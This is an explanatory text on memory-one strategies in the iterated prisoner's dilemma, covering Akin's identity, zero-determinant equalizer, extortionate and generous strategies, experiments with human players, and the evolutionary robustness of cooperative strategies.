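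Partners can exploit their opponents, because the definition limits the opponent's payoff but not the partner's. If a Grim player meets (0, 1, 1, 1), for example, the opponent's first defection makes the Grim player defect forever. The opponent goes back to cooperating, so the Grim player earns T in every round after that.

### Rival strategies

A rival strategy never earns less than its opponent, whatever the opponent does. The difference between the rival's payoff and the opponent's is (T − S)(v3 − v2), so a rival must exploit its opponent at least as often as the opponent exploits it. Wang and Lin (2017), in *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that without discounting this requires

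p4 = 0 and p2 + p3 ≤ 1.

The value of p1 does not matter. Wang and Lin note an exception at the boundary where p2 = 1 and p3 = 0. Such a player can lose if it cooperates in the first round, because it may then keep cooperating with a defector forever.

The condition p4 = 0 is necessary because ALLD would otherwise exploit the player's attempts to escape from mutual defection. The limit on p2 + p3 follows from play against (0, 0, 0, 1). This opponent cooperates once after mutual defection, which lets the player exploit it for one round. It then defects until mutual defection returns, exploiting the player for an average of p3/(1 − p2) rounds, which is more than one exactly when p2 + p3 exceeds 1.

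Rivals can be forgiving. A player using (0.5, 0.7, 0.2, 0) cooperates with probability 0.7 after the other player exploits it, but still never loses in the long run. After it exploits the other player, it cooperates with probability only 0.2, so the opponent gets few chances to exploit its forgiveness. More generally, Akin's identity implies that if p4 = 0 and p3 ≤ 1 − p2, then (1 − p2)v2 ≤ (1 − p2)v3, so v2 ≤ v3 when p2 < 1.

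Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund found that when players discount future rounds, a rival must defect in the first round and satisfy p4 = 0 and δ(p2 + p3) ≤ 1. A player who cooperates in the first round falls behind ALLD by T − S and can never make up the difference. Two rivals therefore defect in every round, while two partners cooperate in every round, so no strategy can be both a partner and a rival with discounting.

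Without discounting, the first round no longer affects average payoffs, and TFT belongs to both classes. It is a partner because b > c, and a rival because v2 = v3 ensures equal average payoffs against every opponent. With b = 3 and c = 1, a TFT player loses to ALLD by 4 in total. Over 200 rounds, that is 0.02 per round, and the average difference approaches zero as the game gets longer.

Grim also belongs to both classes in this limit, as does every strategy (1, p2, p3, 0) with p2 below 1 and p2 + p3 no greater than 1. But they all handle errors badly. To be rivals, they must never cooperate after mutual defection, so only a mistake can end mutual defection. After a mistake in either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, two such players are at least as likely to end up defecting together as cooperating together. When errors are rare, their long-run cooperation rate therefore cannot exceed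 one half, the rate for TFT. Players who remember more than one round can combine the two properties in other ways. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* shows that a tiny fraction of deterministic memory-three strategies are both partners and rivals.

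## How can one player control the other's payoff?

Akin's identity limits how often each outcome can occur when a memory-one player meets any opponent. With the right four probabilities, the player can use this limit to enforce a linear relation between the two average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. For example, it can hold the opponent's payoff at a chosen value or make its own gains three times as large as the opponent's. The opponent's behaviour determines only where on the line the two payoffs fall. Press and Dyson called strategies that enforce such a relation zero-determinant (ZD) strategies.

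### From the identity to a line

Call the player X and the opponent Y, and let πX and πY be their long-run average payoffs. With every term on one side, Akin's identity is

(p1 − 1)v1 + (p2 − 1)v2 + p3v3 + p4v4 = 0,

where v1 to v4 are the shares of rounds that end in CC, CD, DC and DD, with X's move first. In these rounds X earns R, S, T and P, and Y earns R, T, S and P. Suppose that X picks three numbers α, β and γ and sets

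p1 − 1 = αR + βR + γ,

p2 − 1 = αS + βT + γ,

p3 = αT + βS + γ,

p4 = αP + βP + γ.

Substitute these into the identity. The terms with α add up to α times X's average payoff, the terms with β add up to β times Y's, and the terms with γ add up to γ, because the four shares sum to 1. Therefore

απX + βπY + γ = 0.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives this proof, which uses no information about Y's strategy.

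X can't enforce every line, because p1 to p4 must lie between 0 and 1. The first two right-hand sides therefore can't be positive, and the last two can't be negative. Only these signs limit which lines are possible. If the right-hand sides are too large in magnitude, X can multiply α, β and γ by the same small positive number, which leaves the line unchanged and moves the strategy closer to (1, 1, 0, 0), the rule of always repeating one's own last move.

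In the donation game, a memory-one strategy is a ZD strategy exactly when p1 + p4 = p2 + p3. Every reactive strategy meets this condition, but WSLS and Grim do not. If Y cooperates in a fraction x of the rounds, a reactive player with reciprocity r gives Y a payoff of bq + (br − c)x and receives −cq + (b − cr)x. Both payoffs are linear in x, so the possible payoff pairs lie on a line. The table shows one reactive strategy of each of the three best-known kinds, for b = 3 and c = 1.

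| Kind | (p, q) | X's and Y's payoffs if Y always defects | X's and Y's payoffs if Y always cooperates | Enforced relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalizer | (2/3, 1/3) | −0.33 and 1 | 2.33 and 1 | πY = 1 |
| Extortionate | (5/7, 0) | 0 and 0 | 2.29 and 1.14 | πX = 2πY |
| Generous | (1, 2/7) | −0.29 and 0.86 | 2 and 2 | 2 − πX = 2(2 − πY) |

The extortionate and generous players in the table have the same degree of reciprocity, 5/7, so they reward cooperation equally. The only difference is that the generous player's probability of cooperating is higher by 2/7 after either move by the opponent.

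The name "zero-determinant" comes from Press and Dyson's proof. They gave each of the four outcomes a number and showed that the long-run average of these numbers is proportional to the determinant of a four-by-four matrix. X alone controls one column, (p1 − 1, p2 − 1, p3, p4), Y alone controls another, and the last column contains the four numbers. If X makes its column equal to the last one, the matrix has two identical columns, so its determinant and the long-run average are both zero. *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* (2015) prefers the name "autocratic strategies" because it considers the enforced line, rather than the vanishing determinant, to be what matters.

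Press found these strategies by accident, as he explains in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), an online discussion of the paper. He was searching by computer for pairs of strategies where neither player would gain by switching to another, and his program kept crashing. The crashes all lay on one plane in the space of strategies, where a player's strategy has no effect on that player's own score. The program relied on there always being an effect. Press showed the result to Dyson, who sent back the general equations a day later.

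### Fixing the other player's payoff

Setting α = 0 removes X's own payoff from the equation and leaves πY = −γ/β, a constant. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had already described such strategies in 1997 and called them equalizers. X can choose p1 and p4, which determine the other two probabilities, and Y's payoff is then

πY = [(1 − p1)P + p4R] / [(1 − p1) + p4].

This is a weighted average of P and R, and X can place it anywhere between them by choosing the weights.

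With the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, X can hold Y's average payoff at 2 by playing the strategy (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3). To set its probability of cooperating in the next round, X starts with 1 if it cooperated in the last round and 0 if it defected. It then subtracts 1/3 for each point Y earned above 2 in that round, or adds 1/3 for each point below 2. After CD, for instance, Y has earned 5, so X cooperates with probability 1 − 3/3 = 0.

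*Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) uses this kind of bookkeeping to show how tightly X controls Y's payoff. For each point by which Y's expected total exceeds 2 per round, X's probability of cooperating falls by 1/3. A probability can't change by more than 1 overall, so Y's expected total stays within 3 points of the target, however long the game lasts. After 300 rounds, Y's expected average is within 0.01 of 2.

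Ueda's bound also covers opponents whose behaviour never settles into a stable pattern. For example, an opponent might alternate between blocks of cooperation and defection, each three times as long as the last. The shares of the four outcomes then never converge, but a TFT player's expected total payoff still stays within T − S of the opponent's.

If the game may end after any round, equalizers, extortionate strategies and generous strategies exist only when the expected game is long enough. Ichinose and Masuda (2017), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, derived the continuation probability above which each type exists. They also proved that the only other strategies that enforce a linear relation between the players' payoffs are those that cooperate with the same probability in every round.

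X can't fix Y's payoff below P or above R. If Y always defects, it earns T or P in each round, so its average payoff is at least P. If Y always cooperates, it earns R or S in each round, so its average payoff is at most R.

The same reasoning shows why X can't fix its own payoff. Against ALLC, X earns R or T in every round and so averages at least R. Against ALLD, it earns S or P and averages at most P. Since R is greater than P, X's average payoff can't be the same against both. Setting β = 0 in the equations leads to the same conclusion, because the signs of the first and last require α ≤ 0 and those of the middle two require α ≥ 0. Both α and γ must then be 0, which gives the strategy of always repeating one's own last move.

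An equalizer by itself gives Y no reason to cooperate, because Y earns the same whatever it does. Press and Dyson suggest that X could slowly change the payoff it sets for Y, raising it when Y behaves as X wants. X could reward any property of Y's last 1,000 moves this way. Two players who understand equalizers could also agree to set each other's payoff to R. Neither could then gain by defecting, and each could lower the other's payoff as a penalty.

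### Demanding a larger share

An extortionate strategy enforces

πX − P = χ(πY − P), with χ > 1.

A player's surplus is its average payoff minus the payoff from mutual defection. X's surplus is always χ times Y's. To set its probability of cooperating after each outcome, X takes its own surplus in that outcome, subtracts χ times Y's, and multiplies the result by a small positive number φ. It then adds 1 if it cooperated in the last round.

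Press and Dyson's example uses the conventional payoffs and χ = 3. All four probabilities are then valid if φ is at most 1/13, and Press and Dyson chose half that, 1/26.

| Last round | X's surplus | Y's surplus | X's surplus − 3 × Y's | X's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

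The strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) looks like an unreliable form of reciprocity. X usually returns cooperation but sometimes exploits it, and X never cooperates after both players defect.

If Y always cooperates, every round is CC or DC. X leaves CC with probability 4/26 and returns to it with probability 7/26, so there are seven CC rounds for every four DC rounds. X therefore averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73, and Y averages (7 × 3)/11, or about 1.91. X's surplus is 2.73, three times Y's surplus of 0.91.

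Press and Dyson show that when X is an extortioner, both players earn the most if Y always cooperates. Y then gets 1.91, compared with 1 if it always defects, and X gets more than the 3 it would earn from mutual cooperation. In the donation game, this result holds because a reactive extortioner's degree of reciprocity always exceeds the threshold c/b. Extortioners are also rivals, since they never cooperate after mutual defection and their p2 and p3 add up to less than 1.

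Raising χ increases X's best payoff but weakens Y's incentive to cooperate. At χ = 10, X would get about 4.13 and Y about 1.31 if Y always cooperated. As χ grows, X's best payoff approaches 13/3, while Y's payoff approaches 1, which Y could get by always defecting. At χ = 1, both players get the same surplus, and with the largest possible φ the strategy is TFT.

Press and Dyson tested extortion against what they called an evolutionary player. This opponent repeatedly makes small changes to its four probabilities to raise its own payoff, without considering why X plays as it does or whether X might change. They set χ at 5, for which the best payoffs are 3.94 for X and 1.59 for Y. In ten runs, they varied how easily Y could change each probability. Y reached the payoff it gets from full cooperation in all ten, and in a much larger number of other trials. Press and Dyson did not prove that such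 an opponent always does so.

A learner that takes only small improving steps could fail to reach full cooperation, even though full cooperation would give it a higher payoff. If Y begins by always defecting, play settles at mutual defection (DD), and the only change that affects Y's payoff is to cooperate occasionally after DD. This raises Y's payoff if T + S is greater than 2P, as it is in every donation game and with the conventional payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma where P is close to R, it can lower Y's payoff instead, and the learner would then go on defecting.

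### Taking the larger share of the loss

Generous ZD strategies use the same kind of line but measure from R:

R − πX = χ(R − πY), with χ > 1.

If cooperation is incomplete, X's payoff falls short of R by χ times as much as Y's does. Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out one such strategy for the conventional payoffs. With χ = 2 its vector is (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), so X always cooperates after Y cooperates. After Y defects, X cooperates with probability 1/8 if X cooperated in that round and 1/4 if X defected too. An unconditional defector averages 1.89 against this strategy, 1.11 short of R, and leaves X with 0.78, which is 2.22 short.

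On this line, the players either both earn R or both earn less, because two players can't both average more than R. Generous ZD strategies are therefore partners, and unlike Grim, they never exploit an opponent to earn more than R. Akin calls them compliers. In the donation game, GTFT is a generous ZD strategy as long as its forgiveness probability q is below 1 − c/b. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 1/3, its χ is 7/3. As q approaches 1 − c/b, χ grows without bound, and at that limit GTFT becomes an equalizer.

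Generous and extortionate strategies both give Y an incentive to cooperate fully, since Y earns the most by doing so. A player who knew that Y would cooperate fully would prefer extortion, which earns that player more than R. If Y might not cooperate fully, the choice depends on how much Y would cooperate against each strategy.

### What a longer memory can't do

Y cannot escape X's line by remembering more than one round, because Akin's identity holds against every opponent. Press and Dyson's theorem about memory is more general, because it applies to any fixed memory-one strategy for X, not just ZD strategies. Whatever Y does, some memory-one strategy for Y would give each player the same average payoff as the strategy Y actually uses.

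We can find this strategy by recording how often Y cooperates after CC, CD, DC and DD, with X's move written first. Call these frequencies q̄1 to q̄4. Y may cooperate after some CC rounds and defect after others for many reasons, but X cooperates with probability p1 after every CC round, whatever happened earlier. The share of rounds in which CC follows CC is therefore v1·p1·q̄1, where v1 is the share of rounds that end in CC. The other transitions work similarly. Adding up the transitions into each outcome gives vM = v, where M is the transition matrix for X and a memory-one player who uses the four frequencies as probabilities. This player would therefore produce the same shares of the four outcomes against X as Y does, as long as the opening moves have no lasting effect.

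Suppose, for example, that X uses TFT and Y keeps cooperating three times and then defecting, which requires a memory of three rounds. Play cycles through DC, CC, CC and CD, and each player averages 2.75 with the conventional payoffs. Y cooperates after half of the CC rounds and after every DC and CD round. A memory-one player who cooperated with probability 1/2 after CC and always cooperated after DC and CD would spend the same share of rounds in each state and also average 2.75. The argument also covers a Y player who changes strategy from round to round, because only the frequencies matter.

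If X responds only to the last round, Y loses nothing by doing the same. The economist Drew Fudenberg gave Press and Dyson a simple explanation for this. Only what the players remember carries over from one round to the next, so a player has a reason to take past moves into account only if the opponent does. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025) explain that a strategy that remembers n rounds has a best response that also remembers only n rounds. Zeleny, Levinsky and Neyman (2020), in *Should I Remember more than you?*, proved similar results for more general kinds of strategy and for games with discounting.

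The theorem covers one pair of players in which X's strategy stays fixed, so it doesn't guarantee that a single memory-one strategy can replace Y's longer one against every opponent. The frequencies q̄1 to q̄4 come from play against a particular X and would usually differ against another. A player with a long memory can therefore behave like one memory-one strategy against TFT and like another against ALLC. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2019) studied memory-one players numerically and found that their short memory limited their performance when they faced several opponents.

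The theorem also doesn't cover Y's payoff against a copy of itself, since the copy may have a long memory too. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) notes that this payoff can depend on how much the players remember. The payoff matters in a population because a successful strategy meets copies of itself more often as it spreads.

Y also can't use the theorem to work out in advance which short strategy to use. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) points out that Y can't average over outcomes that haven't happened yet. Press and Dyson acknowledge that Y would have to play or simulate the game long enough to measure the frequencies of the outcomes before switching to the short strategy.

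### Does extortion dominate?

The title of Press and Dyson's paper refers to strategies that "dominate any evolutionary opponent". An extortioner never earns less than its opponent, but this is weaker than dominance in game theory, where one strategy dominates another if it never earns less against the same opponent, whatever that opponent does, and sometimes earns more. Extortion doesn't dominate TFT in this sense. When an extortioner meets a TFT player, their payoffs must be equal and one surplus must be χ times the other, so both surpluses are zero. The extortioner earns P, while a second TFT player would have earned R if neither made mistakes.

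Two extortioners who meet also earn zero surplus, because each surplus must be χ times the other. Sigmund and Nowak raised this objection in their comment on Press and Dyson. They argued that Press and Dyson's "evolutionary" opponent adapts rather than evolves, because evolution requires a population. They added that a strategy spreading through a population will meet itself more and more often.

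Shulman objected to claims that extortion had overturned the lessons of Axelrod's tournaments, which rewarded points rather than matches won. Shulman describes a tournament of about 20 strategies in which Stewart and Plotkin counted both points and wins. An extortioner with χ = 2 won the second-most matches but scored the second-fewest points. ALLD won the most matches and scored the fewest points. A generous ZD strategy, also with χ = 2, finished about one percentage point ahead of GTFT on points, and GTFT finished about five points ahead of TFT.

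An opponent can also refuse to cooperate. Press and Dyson compared this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Against the extortioner X with χ = 3, an opponent Y that always defects lowers its own payoff by 0.91 per round and X's by 2.73. Refusing makes sense if it persuades X to demand less. If X will never change, Y only loses by refusing, so Y's best choice depends on whether it thinks X will respond.

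### Experiments with people

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students in Kiel and Hamburg each play 60 rounds against a computer program. They did not tell the students how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they faced. The payoffs were the conventional values scaled to 50, 30, 10 and 0 euro cents. Two of the four programs were extortionate and two were generous, each type having a strong version (χ = 3) and a mild one (χ = 1.5). Students would have earned the most by cooperating fully, whichever program they faced.

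Both extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, as the theory requires. But they earned only 19.2 and 20.8 cents per round, compared with 23.5 and 23.7 cents for the generous programs. The strong extortioner would have earned about 37 cents if students had always cooperated, but students cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds against extortioners and 67.7 per cent against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 facing a generous program.

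Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment. A student who cooperated ten percentage points less against the strong extortioner lost 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Slow learning alone doesn't explain the result, because the generous programs were just as complicated and rewarded cooperation about as strongly. But students playing the generous programs didn't have to choose between high payoffs and equal ones. More than half of the students said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

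In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students and the two strong programs. They varied the number of rounds and whether students were told they were playing a fixed computer program. Each combination of program, number of rounds and information had 32 students.

| Rounds | Told about the program? | Program with the higher average score |
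|---|---|---|
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate (2.94 against 2.26) |
| 500 | No | Generous |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference |
| 60 | No | Generous |

Extortion did better only when students knew what they were playing and had 500 rounds to learn. They then cooperated about as often with the extortionate program (68 per cent) as with the generous one (65 per cent). Cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds the extortioner averaged 3.13, slightly more than mutual cooperation would have earned it but well below its maximum of 3.73. Cooperation rates were similar, so the gap between the programs' scores came mostly from the lines they enforced, since a generous player bears most of the loss when cooperation is incomplete.

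The two experiments agree where their conditions match, with generosity earning more over 60 rounds against an unidentified opponent. Students who played 500 rounds against an unidentified extortioner became less cooperative, so extra time alone didn't help the extortioner. In their later review, Hilbe and colleagues attribute the difference to fairness, which seems to matter less to people who know they are playing a program. Wang and colleagues add that people need time to work out a strategy that makes random choices. Their design can't separate the effect of knowing that the opponent is a machine from the effect of knowing that its strategy is fixed. Either could make resistance seem pointless, and the second is the reason in Press and Dyson's theory.

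These experiments show how people respond to extortion, but not whether they would use it. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had students play 49 rounds against one another. Without a bonus, players cooperated in 55 per cent of rounds, and some behaved much like generous ZD players. When a player could win an extra €10 by earning at least ten per cent more than the partner, cooperation fell to 35 per cent and behaviour resembling extortion appeared. Partners retaliated by defecting, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative. The extortioners earned less from the game itself than the generous players and came out ahead only because of the bonus.

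Extortion can also be profitable without a bonus if one player has more power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace their partner, who then earned nothing for a time. Those who used this power to extort earned 27.1 cents per round, compared with 22.1 cents for those who didn't. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that people tried to extort in several kinds of social dilemma, but succeeded only in those where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In the others, their attempts caused cooperation to break down.

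## Which memory-one strategies last in an evolving population?

If players never make mistakes, no deterministic strategy is permanently safe, because mutants that behave exactly like the residents can accumulate by chance. Some strategies still last much longer than others. Generous strategies last relatively long, while extortionate ones thrive mainly in populations of about ten players or fewer.

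### Drift and indirect invasion

A resident strategy is evolutionarily stable if every rare mutant earns less than the residents. This happens when the mutant earns less from residents than they earn from one another, or earns the same from them but less from its own copies than residents earn from it. Axelrod had argued that reciprocal cooperation was likely to evolve, partly because strategies that lead to it seemed to be evolutionarily stable. Boyd and Lorberbaum's *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (1987) replied that no pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises, can be evolutionarily stable.

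Without errors, two copies of a pure strategy always play the same sequence of moves. A mutant that differs from the residents only in how it would respond to other sequences earns the same as they do, so its success depends on which other mutants appear. Suppose that a few players in a TFT population use suspicious tit-for-tat (STFT), which defects first and then copies, and a few others defect only after two defections in a row. TFT and STFT players exploit each other in alternate rounds and average (T + S)/2. The more forgiving mutants keep cooperating after STFT's first defection, so both sides cooperate from the second round on and these mutants earn more than TFT players.

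*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) studies indirect invasions, in which a neutral mutant spreads and makes it possible for a strategy to invade that could not have done so on its own. In the standard example, ALLC spreads in a population of TFT players, and ALLD then invades. In a long game, an ALLD mutant earns b from each ALLC player and almost nothing from each TFT player, while the residents all earn b − c. ALLD can invade once the share of ALLC exceeds 1 − c/b, which is two thirds when b = 3 and c = 1. This threshold equals the maximum forgiveness q*, because a defector gains as much when two thirds of players always forgive as when every player forgives two thirds of defections.

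Cooperation can also return. STFT and ALLD players defect against each other and among themselves, so STFT can drift into a population of defectors. García and van Veelen then introduce a mutant that cooperates in the first two rounds and copies its opponent after that. An STFT player exploits this mutant once, and the two cooperate from then on. Against ALLD, the mutant loses c twice. With b = 3, c = 1 and a continuation probability of 3/4, the mutant earns more than the defectors once STFT makes up about 26 per cent of the population.

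If the game is long enough, a population can leave any Nash equilibrium by a path of this kind, however much the players remember. García and van Veelen simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 players whose strategies had no fixed limit on complexity. The populations started with ALLD and moved repeatedly between cooperation and defection. In an early study, Fogel saw cooperation emerge from defection but ran most populations for only 200 generations, too few to check whether cooperation would later collapse. García and van Veelen conclude that the level of cooperation depends more on which mutants tend to arise than on how sophisticated the players are.

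### What mistakes change

If every move has some chance of going wrong, every sequence of moves eventually occurs, and a mutant that responds differently to any of them earns a different payoff. Boyd used this fact in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) to show that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable, provided that it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

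ALLD qualifies, because cooperating with an unconditional defector never earns anything in return. When one TFT player defects by mistake, the other would do better to overlook it than to start a series of alternating retaliations, so TFT does not qualify.

Boyd found that a modified TFT does qualify. One way to repair TFT is to have a player who defected by mistake accept one defection in return without retaliating. But that player must distinguish a deserved defection from an unprovoked one, which a memory-one player can't do because both give it the outcome CD. WSLS doesn't rely on this distinction, and in a long donation game with b > 2c, it is the best response to itself after each of the four outcomes.

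Mistakes don't protect every cooperative strategy. They let ALLC replace TFT even without drift, and Baek and colleagues found that ALLC then gives way to either ALLD or anti-tit-for-tat, (0, 1), which cooperates only after the other player defects. According to *Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, mistakes can make a population return to some conditionally cooperative strategies after a small disturbance, but only if the benefit-to-cost ratio is neither too low nor too high.

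### Why extortion fails once it is common

Two extortioners earn no surplus from each other, so extortion becomes less profitable as it spreads. The table shows the average payoffs for an extortioner (χ = 2) and a WSLS player when b = 3 and c = 1.

| Player | Against an extortioner | Against a WSLS player |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 0 | 0.84 |
| WSLS player | 0.42 | 2 |

When the two strategies play each other, the extortioner earns 0.84 and the win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) player earns 0.42. But a rare extortioner in a large WSLS population earns less than the players around it, who earn about 2 by playing each other. A rare WSLS player in a large population of extortioners earns more than they do, because extortioners earn almost nothing against each other.

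In a very small population, extortioners can earn more than WSLS players. Suppose one WSLS player remains among N − 1 extortioners and earns k from each of them. Each extortioner earns χk from the WSLS player and nothing from the others, averaging χk/(N − 1) per opponent. The extortioners therefore earn more when N is below 1 + χ. Hilbe and colleagues derived this threshold and also simulated populations that could adopt any memory-one strategy. Extortion did well only in populations of up to about ten. In larger ones, strategies resembling WSLS took over and average payoffs rose.

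Extortioners can coexist with unconditional cooperators, because each type earns more than the other when it is rare. Hilbe and colleagues calculated that in the donation game the two types balance at a ratio of c(χ − 1) extortioners to b + c cooperators. For χ = 2, b = 3 and c = 1, one player in five is an extortioner and both types average 1.83. An ALLD mutant in this mixture would earn 2.4, so the balance doesn't last.

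Extortion can still help cooperation get started. A population with only ALLD and WSLS may remain at defection for a long time, because WSLS outperforms ALLD only once it is already common. Extortioners earn the same as defectors and can replace them by drift, and WSLS can then replace the extortioners. TFT provides a similar route. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) found the same transient role for extortion in large populations where strategies change gradually. Extortion led from selfish strategies to generous ones, which other strategies could then undermine.

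Extortion is more likely to succeed when the two players come from separate populations, because extortioners then never play each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund modelled hosts that each interact with a group of symbionts, organisms that live inside them. When both species evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. Hosts that made their symbionts cooperate did even better by switching to ALLD, which ended the extortion. When the symbionts evolved faster, they gained at first by adapting to their hosts. In the long run, though, the slower hosts evolved to extort them and received more than 90 per cent of the surplus on average. Biologists call this advantage of evolving slowly the Red King effect.

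Equalizers have a similar weakness. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, studied the equalizer (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which holds every opponent to 2 under the conventional payoffs. It averages 2.45 against WSLS, so it outscores WSLS in direct play. But copies of the equalizer earn only 2 from one another, while WSLS players earn 3. WSLS eliminated the equalizer from every starting mixture in Adami and Hintze's equations, and simulations with 1,024 players gave similar results.

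Some cooperators do lose to this equalizer. Adami and Hintze tested a forgiving strategy, (0.935, 0.229, 0.266, 0.42), whose users average 2.11 against one another. The equalizer has the advantage because it averages 2.125 against them. Yet when Adami and Hintze started populations with the equalizer and allowed mutation, the populations evolved towards the forgiving strategy within about 500 generations. A ZD strategy must satisfy an exact equation, so most of its mutants are no longer ZD and don't control anyone's payoff.

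### How generous a robust strategy can be

A single neutral mutant is enough to violate evolutionary stability. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead use evolutionary robustness, which allows mutants to take over by chance as long as none has a fixation probability above 1/N in a population of size N.

Let πmr be a mutant's average payoff against a resident, πrm the resident's payoff in the same game, and πmm and πrr what each type earns from its own kind. When selection is weak, so that payoff differences only slightly affect whom players copy, a resident is robust against a mutant exactly when

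(N − 2)πmm + (2N − 1)πmr ≤ (N + 1)πrm + 2(N − 2)πrr.

In a large population, this means that when mutants make up one third of the population, they must not earn more than residents. Doing well against a lone mutant isn't enough, because under weak selection even a disadvantageous mutant may become common by chance.

For a generous ZD resident, the criterion reduces to a limit on χ. If a mutant falls m short of R against a resident, the resident falls χm short. Residents earn R from one another, and mutants can earn at most R from their own kind. After substituting these payoffs, the terms in R cancel, leaving (N + 1)χm ≤ (2N − 1)m. A generous ZD strategy is therefore robust against every mutant if

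1 < χ ≤ (2N − 1)/(N + 1).

Stewart and Plotkin define χ as the inverse of the ratio used here, so their version sets a minimum for χ. They also proved that when N is greater than 2, selection favours one of these robust strategies replacing any ZD strategy that doesn't cooperate fully with itself.

For GTFT, the limit on χ also limits forgiveness. The table shows both limits for b = 3 and c = 1.

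| Population size | Maximum χ | Maximum forgiveness q for GTFT |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 1.97 | 0.28 |
| Very large | 2 | 0.29 |

In a very large population, the maximum q is (b − c)/(2b + c), or 2/7 here. GTFT is a Nash equilibrium with any q up to 2/3, but most of those values are too forgiving to be robust under weak selection. Even q = 1/3 is slightly too high, since it gives χ = 7/3.

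WSLS isn't robust under weak selection either. When ALLD plays WSLS, ALLD earns 0.5 less than R and the WSLS player earns 2.5 less, a shortfall five times as large. This isn't enough for ALLD to replace WSLS, because defectors earn nothing from one another. A mutant that inflicted similar losses but cooperated with its own kind could replace it, and Stewart and Plotkin found a strategy that selection favours over WSLS.

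Stewart and Plotkin then simulated populations in which mutants could use any memory-one strategy. Except when very small, these populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous ZD strategies than chance would predict. Because those strategies and their close neighbours occupy only a tiny part of the strategy space, the populations could still have spent most of their time elsewhere. Strategies near WSLS also did well. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund had found that selection doesn't favour ZD strategies as a whole, and Stewart and Plotkin found the same, with the generous ones as an exception.

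### Cooperators, defectors and alternators

When selection is strong and the population is large, a mutant that earns less than the residents while rare has almost no chance of spreading. Robustness then becomes the same condition as Nash equilibrium. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, used this condition to classify all the robust memory-one strategies. Apart from equalizers, which drift away quickly because every mutant is neutral against them, there are three types:

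- Self-cooperators have p1 = 1 and settle into mutual cooperation with their own kind. The robust ones in the donation game are the partner strategies.
- Self-defectors have p4 = 0 and settle into mutual defection. They are robust if p1 < 1 − (b/c − 1)p3 and p2 < 1 − (b/c)p3.
- Self-alternators have p2 = 0 and p3 = 1, so two of them take turns exploiting each other. They are robust if p1 < 2c/(b + c) and p4 < (b − c)/(b + c).

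In the proof, a mutant differs from the resident by a small change to one probability. If the change alters the mutant's payoff against residents, changing the probability in one direction or the other must raise it. A resident can therefore resist all such mutants only if small changes do not affect their payoffs, as happens when play settles into one of these three patterns or when the resident is an equalizer. TFT and Grim both have p1 = 1 and p4 = 0. With rare errors, players using either strategy spend some of their time in mutual defection, so a strategy that always returns to cooperation can invade.

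Under weak selection, defectors and alternators are no longer robust in a prisoner's dilemma with 2R > T + S, because a mutant that earns more against copies of itself can replace them. The next table compares the two cases for a large population with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Strategy | Robust under strong selection? | Robust under weak selection? |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC | No | No |
| ALLD | Yes | No |
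| TFT | No | No |
| GTFT with q = 1/4 | Yes | Yes |
| GTFT with q = 1/3 | Yes | No |
| WSLS | Yes | No |
| Extortioner with χ = 2 | No | No |
| Alternator (1/4, 0, 1, 1/4) | Yes | No |

In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, populations spent more than 97 per cent of their time close to one of the three types. A population of robust cooperators can still drift among other strategies with p1 = 1, some of which are too forgiving to resist defectors. How long cooperation lasts therefore depends on what share of self-cooperators is robust. Under the inequalities, 71 per cent of self-cooperators and 13 per cent of self-defectors are robust when b/c = 3. When b/c = 1.5, the figures are 21 and 30 per cent.

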